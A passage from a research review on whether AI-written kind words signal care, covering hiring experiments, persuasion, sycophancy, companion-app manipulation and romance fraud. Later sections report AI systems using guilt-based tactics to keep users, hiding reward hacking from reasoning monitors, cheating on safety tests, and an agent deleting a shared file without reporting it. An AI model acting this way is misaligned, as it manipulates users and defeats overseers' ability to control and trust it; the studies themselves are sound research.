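The size of the damage depends on how it is measured. The 4–9% figure comes from the readers' uncertainty and the logarithm of their squared errors. The plain average of their squared errors barely changed, rising from 0.30 to 0.31. Readers had little accuracy to lose because they were already bad at the task. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than their original 0.30.

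ChatGPT seemed to make readers more accurate about writers from countries where English isn't a main language. Readers' errors fell by about a sixth for these writers but rose by nearly a fifth for writers from English-speaking countries. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English still knew their trade's vocabulary and could use it to get better results from ChatGPT. This finding is tentative because it wasn't significant on their other measure of accuracy.

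### The part of the letter that recruiters cared about

Two field experiments in the Netherlands suggest that recruiters look for something AI didn't supply. In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 137 students who were about to graduate and look for work. The students had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only some could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from those firms graded the letters without knowing that AI was involved in the study.

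Access to ChatGPT raised the letters' quality by about 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained most. But it didn't make recruiters more likely to want to interview the applicants. ChatGPT improved the generic parts, such as the introduction and conclusion, while recruiters cared most about clarity and about why the applicant wanted the job. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help explaining their motivation, but that section didn't get noticeably better. Clarity didn't improve either because, although ChatGPT removed 39% of the grammatical mistakes, it used longer words.

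In the second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. Some recruiters knew which letters had involved ChatGPT, and others knew only that some had. On average, knowing which ones made no difference to the grades. But the recruiters who knew gave higher grades to the best letters written without AI and were more likely to invite their writers to the next stage. Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that recruiters were no better than chance at telling which letters had involved ChatGPT, so they couldn't have rewarded those writers without being told.

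The students used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. A newer LLM could generate questions about an applicant's past projects and turn the answers into a convincing paragraph about motivation. The applicant would still have to supply the answers or let the LLM invent them.

### From job applications to condolences

Employers read a job application, unlike a condolence letter, to learn whether the applicant can do the work and wants to do it. Economists disagree about which of these a cover letter reveals. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Fradkin argued that cover letters mostly test effort and seldom show skill. Cowgill replied that a letter can show real interest when an employer might otherwise doubt that the applicant would accept the job, and that other parts of an application can show skill.

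An applicant's interest in a job is more like caring about a friend than their ability is, because interest and caring are both about what a person wants. Most of the hiring evidence concerns ability, but the Dutch finding concerns motivation. It suggests that AI improves general phrases more easily than reasons specific to the writer. The same should be true of personal messages, where private memories still have to come from the sender.

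Applicants also compete with each other. An employer with 63 applications usually hires one person at most, so every applicant has a reason to make their letter look as good as possible. Friends writing to a widow don't compete, because she can accept sympathy from all of them. Galdin and Silbert expect LLMs to do the most harm when senders write to persuade, and to help when they write to inform. By that reasoning, their findings apply better to a first message on a dating app, where strangers compete for attention, than to a condolence from an old friend. An apology is somewhere in between, since the offender usually wants something from the victim.

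Shared history makes an even bigger difference. More than 99.9% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's data came from people who had never worked for that employer, whereas a friend's letter arrives after years of other evidence. In the earlier example, a bereaved woman was 86% confident in a colleague after reading a thoughtful note, but widespread AI use reduced that to 66%. If she had been 95% sure of the colleague before reading it, her confidence would have fallen only from 99% to 96%. AI-written notes should therefore reduce trust most between people who don't know each other well. New acquaintances, like newcomers to Freelancer.com, would have no reputation to rely on.

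Employers also see whether a worker finishes the job, and if they hire often, they can notice that good letters no longer predict good work. Friends may learn from one another's later behavior who cares about them, but they seldom find out who wrote a particular note, and most people receive too few condolences to notice a pattern. So there is little reason to expect recipients of personal messages to adjust within a month, as employers did, or to expect the link between kind words and trust to fall by the same 52%.

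The way AI weakens the evidence in hiring is more likely to carry over to personal messages than the size of the effect. In several of these studies, LLMs help weak writers most, so good writing should reveal less about the sender. People who come to doubt the wording will probably give more weight to things an LLM can't do for the sender, such as visiting, much as employers turned to reputation.

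To apply Cowgill and colleagues' model here, we need to know whether uncaring people gain more from LLMs than caring ones, which is much less clear. Weak writers aren't necessarily uncaring friends. Caring people may even gain more, because they know more about the recipient and can give the LLM better material, as the experts with limited English seem to have done. On the other hand, uncaring people start with less to say, so they have more room to improve. The hiring data can't show which group gains more because they don't include a measure of care.

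The finding about editing time also needs a direct test in personal messages. People who spend longer revising an AI-written condolence may be better friends afterwards, but worried people and perfectionists may spend longer too. Experiments on AI-written apologies and thank-you notes have mostly measured impressions of imaginary senders, so they have no outcome comparable to whether a hired worker finished the job. Researchers could record how long real senders spend on messages to bereaved friends, with and without an LLM, and ask the recipients six months later who had called, visited or helped.

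## Can warm AI-written words persuade people who distrust their source?

AI-written words can change the minds of people who trust AI less than they would trust a person. In the clearest experiments, however, the persuasion comes from arguments or from approval of what the reader has done, and a warm tone adds little. Warmth may have more influence indirectly, because a friendly manner can make people less wary of a chatbot, and training a chatbot to be warm can change what it tells them.

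Employers on Freelancer.com read tailored letters as evidence about the applicants, so they gave them less weight once the letters no longer predicted good work. But words can also affect a reader who doesn't treat them as evidence about the writer, just as a sad song can upset someone who knows the singer is only performing.

### Trust, comfort and persuasion

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a fight with her brother, and it replies that anyone would have been furious. She may come to trust the chatbot, meaning she believes it is competent or well-intentioned. She may feel understood. She may also change her mind about the fight or decide not to call her brother.

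These outcomes don't have to go together. She could see the chatbot as software that doesn't care about her, but still feel better and call her brother. Or she could find its reply irritating but still conclude that he should apologize first. Most experiments on AI-written comfort measured whether people felt understood, and most on AI-written apologies measured what readers thought of the sender. To learn whether the words persuade people, researchers have to compare people's views before and after reading, or compare people who read different things.

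Asking readers how persuasive they found a message is a poor way to measure whether it persuaded them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which participants judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. In another, participants thought the source was less competent after learning it was AI, but they were just as willing to use or share its advice. The survey finds mixed results on labels overall, which may be partly because researchers measured different things.

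### Arguments can persuade without trust

In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) measured trust and persuasion separately. Participants read about a difficult legal decision, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole or accept a defendant's insanity plea, and rated their support for it from 0 to 100. They then read an argument for or against it and rated their support again. Some participants believed the argument came from a "legal advisor", while others believed the same argument came from an "AI legal advisor".

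In the first experiment, with 196 people, an argument for parole raised support by 5.1 points on average, and an argument against it lowered support by 8.9. For the insanity plea, the shifts were 8.8 and 7.3 points. The stated source made no significant difference to these shifts, but average approval was lower for the AI advisor than for the human one, at 54 versus 62 out of 100 in the parole case (a gap just short of statistical significance) and 49 versus 59 in the insanity case. People who approved of the advisor didn't change their minds any more than people who disapproved.

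In the second experiment, 211 people each considered one case and heard from both advisors, who took opposite sides. Participants could easily side with the human, but the AI advisor's arguments still changed their minds about as much. The gap in approval grew to 23 points in the insanity case.

Aydin and Malle also asked these participants about two kinds of trust. Performance trust, the belief that an advisor is capable and reliable, averaged 3.14 for the AI advisor and 3.47 for the human. Moral trust, the belief that an advisor is ethical, sincere and benevolent, averaged 2.54 for the AI and 3.48 for the human, a gap almost three times as large. Moral trust is close to what Fiske and colleagues call warmth. Participants doubted the AI advisor's intentions more than its ability, but this doubt didn't make its arguments less persuasive.

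A larger experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), also found that labels made little difference to persuasion. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the message raised support for the policy by 9.74 points out of 100. People who saw the AI label shifted 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, and about as much as those who saw no label. Neither difference was significant.

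The experiment can't rule out a modest label effect. The 95% confidence interval includes a loss of up to 2.89 points compared with the human label, almost a third of the average shift. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who didn't believe the label, the estimated loss rose to 1.82 points, still just short of statistical significance. Older participants also responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

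Participants also judged the message about equally accurate whichever label they saw. This gives little sign that the label made them doubt the content, so the result doesn't show people following advice they distrust. Aydin and Malle's experiments involved fewer people and only two legal cases, but they are better evidence that people can be persuaded by a source they distrust.

Arguments can work without trust because readers can assess them for themselves. But someone who reads "I'm so sorry for your loss" has to take the writer's word for what the writer feels. Distrust should therefore weaken expressions of sympathy more than it weakens policy arguments.

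Gallegos and colleagues also predict a larger penalty for AI authorship if LLMs write more personal, human-sounding appeals. The messages they tested were logical and full of evidence, and they were about policies on which few people had firm opinions. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence about whether an AI label would weaken a plea from a friend.

### Telling people they were right

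Telling people that they behaved well is closer to ordinary kindness than a legal argument is. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an AI system's tendency to excessively agree with, flatter or validate its users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how common sycophancy is and how it affects people in a dispute. Pranav Khadpe, who ran the experiments on John's apology, also worked on this study.

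Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 LLMs with people who had responded to similar questions, and found that the LLMs approved of the user's actions 49% more often. They also gave the LLMs 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against all of these writers, but the LLMs approved of their actions 51% of the time. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and others in the study, so the rate may be different now.

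Three experiments then tested how approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an LLM for eight rounds. Some received replies that approved of their behavior, and others received replies that didn't. The table shows how much higher or lower the group that received approval scored on seven-point scales.

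| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with varied source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still significant, for real disputes, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Approval also made participants less likely to apologize or admit fault when they wrote to the other person: 50% of those who had received approval did so, compared with 75% of the others.

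In the second experiment, half of the participants believed that a person had written the reply they read, and half believed that an AI system had, though AI wrote every reply. Participants trusted the supposed person more, by 0.56 points for performance trust and 1.09 for moral trust. As with the legal advisors, they doubted AI's morals more than its competence. Yet approval changed their judgment of the dispute by a similar amount whether they believed it came from a person or from AI. This extends the earlier finding about labels from public policy to personal advice, although the two teams aren't fully independent because Dan Jurafsky belongs to both.

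The first experiment separated the effects of approval and tone. Some replies were warm and human-like, with emotional and informal language, while others were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. Telling users neutrally that they had done nothing wrong had about the same effect as telling them affectionately. This is the most direct evidence that the content of a supportive reply can matter more than its warmth.

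*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports a similar division between what changed people's attitudes and what they enjoyed. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots' one-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, and their validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots also came away thinking they were more intelligent and empathetic.

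Approval works on people who distrust its source, perhaps partly because approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Such a reply can direct a reader's attention to her own grievances and away from her brother's even if she doesn't trust the chatbot. Most people would also rather believe that they behaved well, so they may not examine the reply closely.

Participants' distrust was also incomplete. They often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and approval had a larger effect on people who thought the advice-giver was objective. Someone who believes that a chatbot doesn't care about her may assume that it has no reason to flatter her, much as Lin and Zhang suggested about labeled health posts. The lack of feeling that makes AI's sympathy seem empty might therefore make its judgments seem impartial. But the company behind the chatbot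 has a reason to make it flatter her if the company benefits when users like the chatbot, and in these experiments people were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized.

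Cheng and colleagues also didn't test whether warm wording has more influence when readers think a person chose it. They varied tone in one experiment and the stated source in another, where all the replies were neutral in tone. If readers treat warmth as a sign of good intentions, it should influence them more when it seems to come from a person.

### Friendly manners and false answers

A chatbot's manner may matter more when people can't check what it tells them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people. The participants thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one question from a prepared set and got a false answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively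 than chemotherapy.

Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment. On this account, a friendly manner persuades people by first reducing their distrust.

This result is compatible with tone having no effect in disputes. People who imagine or remember a quarrel know what happened and have some idea of who was to blame. Most people know much less about cancer drugs, so they have to judge the answer partly by how it sounds. A reply can also be conversational without being warm. Sundar notes that generative AI's answers seem tailored because they are shaped around the user's particular question, which doesn't require affection.

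Liao and Sundar also tested ways of making users more careful. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to verify it before continuing, some could choose to click one, and some had no button. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check. Nearly half of participants verified the answer when they had the chance, and some of those who chose to check may have been more skeptical to begin with. Even so, the result suggests that people need to act on a warning before it affects them.

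In the studies so far, the experimenters controlled what the chatbot said. In a real product, making a chatbot warmer can also change its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations so that they sounded warmer but kept the same content, then trained five LLMs on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with known answers about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

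The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on every set of questions. Their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions and 4.9 points higher on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, which is substantial because the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

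| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| An incorrect belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| An incorrect belief and an emotional statement | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user kindly enough, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse false beliefs.

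To check whether retraining alone had caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Apart from one small model that scored lower on general knowledge, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had an effect similar to warm training, but weaker and less consistent.

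Warmth could therefore influence people by changing what a chatbot tells them. A developer who makes a chatbot friendlier may also make it agree more with its users, and Cheng and colleagues found that such agreement makes people less willing to repair a relationship. Nobody has tested both steps together. Ibrahim and colleagues scored the models' answers without showing them to users. Researchers could easily test this by having people discuss a dispute with either a warm or an original model, then asking whether they plan to apologize.

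The link between warmth and error may also be avoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften or avoid the truth when they want to be kind, so models may learn the two habits together from human writing. A good therapist can disagree with a client warmly, and the team proposes training models on conversations like that. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect.

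### Mood, confidences and favors

Warm words might also influence a skeptical reader without convincing them that the writer cares. The words could improve the reader's mood, encourage the reader to confide in the writer, or make the reader want to return a kindness.

The available evidence gives little support to the idea that readers in a good mood examine a request less closely. In the research on sycophantic chatbots, validation made conversations more enjoyable but didn't explain why people's attitudes changed, and a warm tone made no difference in disputes. But these experiments weren't designed to test mood. A more direct test would be to send people either kind or neutral messages, measure their mood, and then make an unrelated request.

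Confiding in a chatbot, for example about loneliness, could make a person easier to persuade because it reveals which appeals might work on them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, cite earlier research in which people revealed more to human-like AI agents and were more likely to do what the agents asked. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* also describes experiments in which disclosing AI authorship did little to weaken messages that matched the recipient's personality. But those participants rated how persuasive the messages were, which doesn't show that the messages changed their minds.

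The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, which attributes AI's power to persuade more to information than to personal tailoring. The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in 91,000 conversations in which an LLM tried to change someone's political views. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of 0.30 percentage points. The persuasive strategies that produced more claims also tended to be more effective, with an average correlation of 0.76.

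That correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The count also doesn't show that the claims themselves changed people's minds, because conversations with more claims may differ in other ways, such as sounding more authoritative. Still, the same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the models' instructions and training. The pattern is also consistent with the evidence that one-sided facts explain why sycophantic chatbots shift attitudes.

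However, findings about political persuasion may not apply to personal relationships. A voter may change her mind about a tax after learning how it works, but a woman deciding whether to forgive her brother already knows most of the facts. She needs a way to tell whether he's sorry, and more checkable claims in his apology wouldn't help her much. Personal attention could matter more in her case, and an experiment about taxes wouldn't show that.

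The urge to reciprocate may depend on what the reader believes about the source. People usually feel they should return a favor, and a thoughtful message is a small favor. In Cao and Li's gratitude experiment, participants who suspected AI use were less willing to return the kindness of a thank-you letter. This fits the idea that people feel they owe less to someone who made little effort. It also suggests that reciprocity is easier to exploit when the reader doesn't suspect AI. But Cao and Li studied letters from a person, and people may still feel some obligation to a chatbot out of habit, even if they think the feeling is silly.

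### Goodbyes in companion apps

People often say goodbye to chatbots, although they could just close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections of real chats. Users who had written more messages were more likely to say goodbye, so a chatbot's maker is more likely to get a warning when its most involved users are about to leave. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers have a reason to keep users talking.

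De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular companion apps, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the chatbot replied with one of six emotionally manipulative tactics. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt about leaving ("You're leaving already?"). Others offered something the user would miss by leaving, such as a selfie, or described physically holding the user back.

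The team then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased what people did after saying goodbye, such as writing more messages, by as much as 14 times. The experiments show that the tactics can delay people who have decided to leave, though the multiple is so large partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why people stayed. Some participants wanted to know what the chatbot had been about to tell them, while others wrote back because they were annoyed at being pressured. In the final experiment, the tactics also made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticize it to others. These effects were strongest when the chatbot's language was needy or coercive.

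Emotional words can therefore change what people do while making them trust the source less. A user who stays to argue with a chatbot that says "I exist solely for you" hasn't accepted the line as evidence of devotion. A company that measured only conversation length could mistake this user's annoyance for attachment. The experiments used brief conversations, so they don't show how someone would respond after months with the same companion. Such a user might feel guilty instead of angry.

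### Romance fraud

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal sends affectionate messages for weeks and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $929 million to confidence and romance scams in 2025 and $8.6 billion to investment fraud. Romance-baiting scams could belong in either category.

AI's share of these losses is unknown. The FBI first reported AI-related scams separately in its figures for 2025, with 22,364 complaints and losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That total covers every type of AI-related scam, including those that fake a voice or video. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* lists romance scams among the frauds in which criminals use AI, but gives no separate figure for them.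 The total may also be too low, because some victims presumably never learn that AI was involved.

A small experiment suggests that AI could be good at earning trust when people think it is human. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange messages for seven days with a person and an LLM. Participants believed that both were human. By the end of the week, they trusted the LLM more than the person, and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. They also sent the LLM 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant called it "a very good listener", and another described its company as "almost addictive".

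On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent (about ten people) agreed to the LLM's request, and 18% (about four) agreed to the person's. The partners recommended different apps for different reasons, so some of the gap may be because one app sounded more useful. The human partners were not professional scammers, and most participants came from a university. Participants had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than handing over savings.

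The LLM may have succeeded because it was warm, because it was attentive, or because participants talked to it more, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also shows how AI-written affection affects readers who don't suspect AI, which is the usual situation with personal messages, but not how it affects people who distrust it.

A few participants did become suspicious, so their experience is closer to that of a distrustful reader. One asked whether the partner was AI because of "how nice and caring" the replies were. The LLM answered that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. Nearly everyone else who had doubts during the week also decided that the partner was human. When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been an LLM, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

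## What do an AI system's kind words reveal about its own values?

An AI system's kind words are very weak evidence about its values, because developers train chatbots to produce them. We can learn more from what a model does when honesty or concern for others conflicts with its task, although it may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

A model can have values in this sense whether or not it has feelings. We can call it well disposed if it tends to choose what is good for the people it affects, even when nobody is checking and another choice would earn it a higher score.

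### Why a chatbot's warmth is so uninformative

A chatbot can produce kind words for everyone with almost no effort, and developers aim for kind wording. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good replies and rewards it for replies that people or other models rate highly. Developers can easily check whether a reply sounds kind, but it is much harder to check whether the model has good values. A developer who has failed to give a model good values will therefore probably still release one that sounds kind.

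Suppose, for illustration, that a user thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model is well disposed. Suppose also that 95% of well-disposed models and 90% of ill-disposed ones would reply kindly, and the rest would reply with contempt. A kind reply would raise the user's confidence only from 70% to 71%, because well-disposed models are only about 1.06 times as likely to give one. A contemptuous reply would be more informative. Ill-disposed models are twice as likely to give one (10% against 5%), so it would lower the user's confidence to 54%.

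Talking to the model for longer doesn't help much. Fifty kind replies would raise her confidence to 0.97 if each were independent evidence, but the same training produced all fifty. If that training made an ill-disposed model polite in one reply, the model will probably be polite in the others too.

People also know a lot about other people. Someone who hears "call me any time" from a new neighbor can remember which earlier neighbors meant it. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models, and a new version may sound about the same as the last one but behave differently.

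### Imitation or weak evidence?

One view is that a model's kind words are imitation and are not evidence of its values. LLMs can write a villain's lines as fluently as a friend's, and an actor who plays a gentle doctor doesn't show us how he treats his own family. If this is right, a model is equally likely to write kind words whether or not its values are kind, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

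The opposing view is that training a model to speak in a certain way also affects what it does, so its words would be some evidence of its values, though weak. An actor formed his habits long before he took the role, but a model has no separate life in which to form them. The same network produces its sympathetic words and, when it works as an agent, its actions, such as deleting a file.

There is some evidence that training spills over in this way. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* concludes that supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model to imitate sample replies, is a high-leverage place to change the safety and behavior of Google's Gemini models. Its tests cover decisions in moral dilemmas and cheating on a programming task as well as answers to harmful requests.

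Bad conduct can also spill over into speech. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure computer code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. If bad conduct tends to come with bad talk, the absence of bad talk is mildly reassuring. But a developer who notices hostile replies will train them away before releasing the model, and may not notice the bad conduct. Released models have therefore all been selected for sounding nice, so their kind words are weaker evidence of good conduct.

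Spillover isn't always beneficial, either. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, the models also became more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. So the second view is right that speech and conduct are connected, but a model that sounds warmer doesn't necessarily treat people better.

### What models say and what they choose

Researchers can test the two views by comparing the values that models state with the choices they make. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows two terms from economics to make this comparison. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern in its decisions in concrete situations. The two should match at least roughly if training shapes both, but they needn't match if the words are pure imitation.

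*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) found that the values two models stated matched poorly with the values implied by their choices. It asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between pairs of values, using five different phrasings. One phrasing asked which value the model acts in favor of in practice. The paper then derived a second ranking from the actions the models chose in a collection of dilemmas.

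The models' rankings of their own values were no help in predicting the rankings shown by their choices. The correlation between the two was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked about their values, yet it came first in their choices. With such a short list of values, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance, so they don't show that models do the opposite of what they profess.

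The models' choices were also more consistent than their statements. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, Claude scored 0.762 for its choices across five contexts and 0.550 for its statements across the five phrasings. GPT-4o's scores were closer together, at 0.692 and 0.629. The values a model states seem to depend partly on how the question is worded.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, who found that models' stated values diverged from their decisions. It also cites Rozen and colleagues, who found that a model's values can look coherent or incoherent depending on how researchers elicit them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the questionnaires. The preferences people state also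 often differ from what their choices reveal, and we don't conclude that everything they say about their values is empty.

A model that chooses an action in a written dilemma is also only saying what it would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoids this problem by making models perform the tasks they choose. It tested 20 models from ten providers, and in one setting told them they had free time to do whatever they liked with a web search tool and a command line.

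All 20 models had similar preferences among questions and work tasks. They tended to avoid obscene material and questions specific to one region. Many of their preferences were "emergent", meaning that the training objectives don't easily explain them. This counts against the idea that models have no preferences for their words to reveal. But it also means that we can't fully infer a model's preferences from its developers' intentions, and preferring some tasks to others isn't the same as caring about people.

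These studies support the first view more than the second, at least for broad statements about values. They are less informative about warmth, because ranking "privacy" above "care" is very different from comforting someone. A better test would measure both how warmly different models speak to users and how well they protect those users' interests. It would be hard to run because developers train for warmth, so there may be few cold models to compare.

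### What developers say they want

Developers say they want their models to be caring, and they publish documents describing the character they intend. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for help that comes from real concern for a user's long-term interests and discourages flattery. It also sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow, under which Claude shouldn't tell even a white lie, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift.

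If training made Claude praise only what it thinks is good, its compliments would be better evidence of its opinion than those of a polite person, who praises bad gifts along with good ones. But a user can't tell from the compliments whether training did this. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on the document shaped that endorsement. For the same reason, Claude writing that it cares about a user isn't strong evidence that it does.

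OpenAI reorganized its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

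A model that had learned only the phrases would sound caring in any situation but might act badly in an unfamiliar one. Learning the reasons should help a model do better there, so OpenAI's approach could in time make its models' words a better guide to their conduct. Researchers would have to test whether it works.

These documents describe what training aims at. Outsiders can compare a model's behavior with what its developer wrote, just as we can check whether a friend kept a specific promise. The documents also give developers another reason to train for kind language, so that language is weaker evidence of whether the rest of the training succeeded.

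### A penalty that changed the words

A mistake at Google shows how training can separate a model's words from its conduct. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this text for misbehavior such as "reward hacking", in which a model takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly.

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

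Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the model's reasoning, fell by 61% during training. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. If shortcuts increased in line with those features of the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

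Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the model's reasoning. Discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The result suggests that training a model's words won't necessarily bring its conduct into line. Its words and conduct moved in opposite directions, presumably because shortcuts still earned rewards and mentioning them did not. This was one small run, and kind words, unlike reasoning, don't report what the model has done. But developers put much more direct pressure on a model's tone than Google accidentally put on this model's reasoning. If a developer rewards "I want what's best for you" in conversation and rewards something else in the model's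 work, the model may well learn both.

The same figures are also a reason to pay attention to what models write. Before the penalty had its effect, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, so a developer who dismissed all of that text as imitation would have ignored excellent evidence. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

### Judging models by what they do

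If words are poor evidence, researchers can instead put models in situations where breaking a rule would help them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with tests of hacking skill. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. None of the instructions prompted models to cheat. Another AI system checked each model's reasoning and actions. It may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

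All five leading models the UK tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked afterwards, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that some models showed awareness of the rules before breaking them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol expressed concern about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. A model can therefore express the right values just before it acts against them. The concern may still have been meaningful, but to find out we would need to know whether models that express concern cheat less often than models that don't. The concern was also useful as a warning, because anyone reading it could have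 stepped in.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares more models. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table shows the results for nine of the 20 models.

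| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
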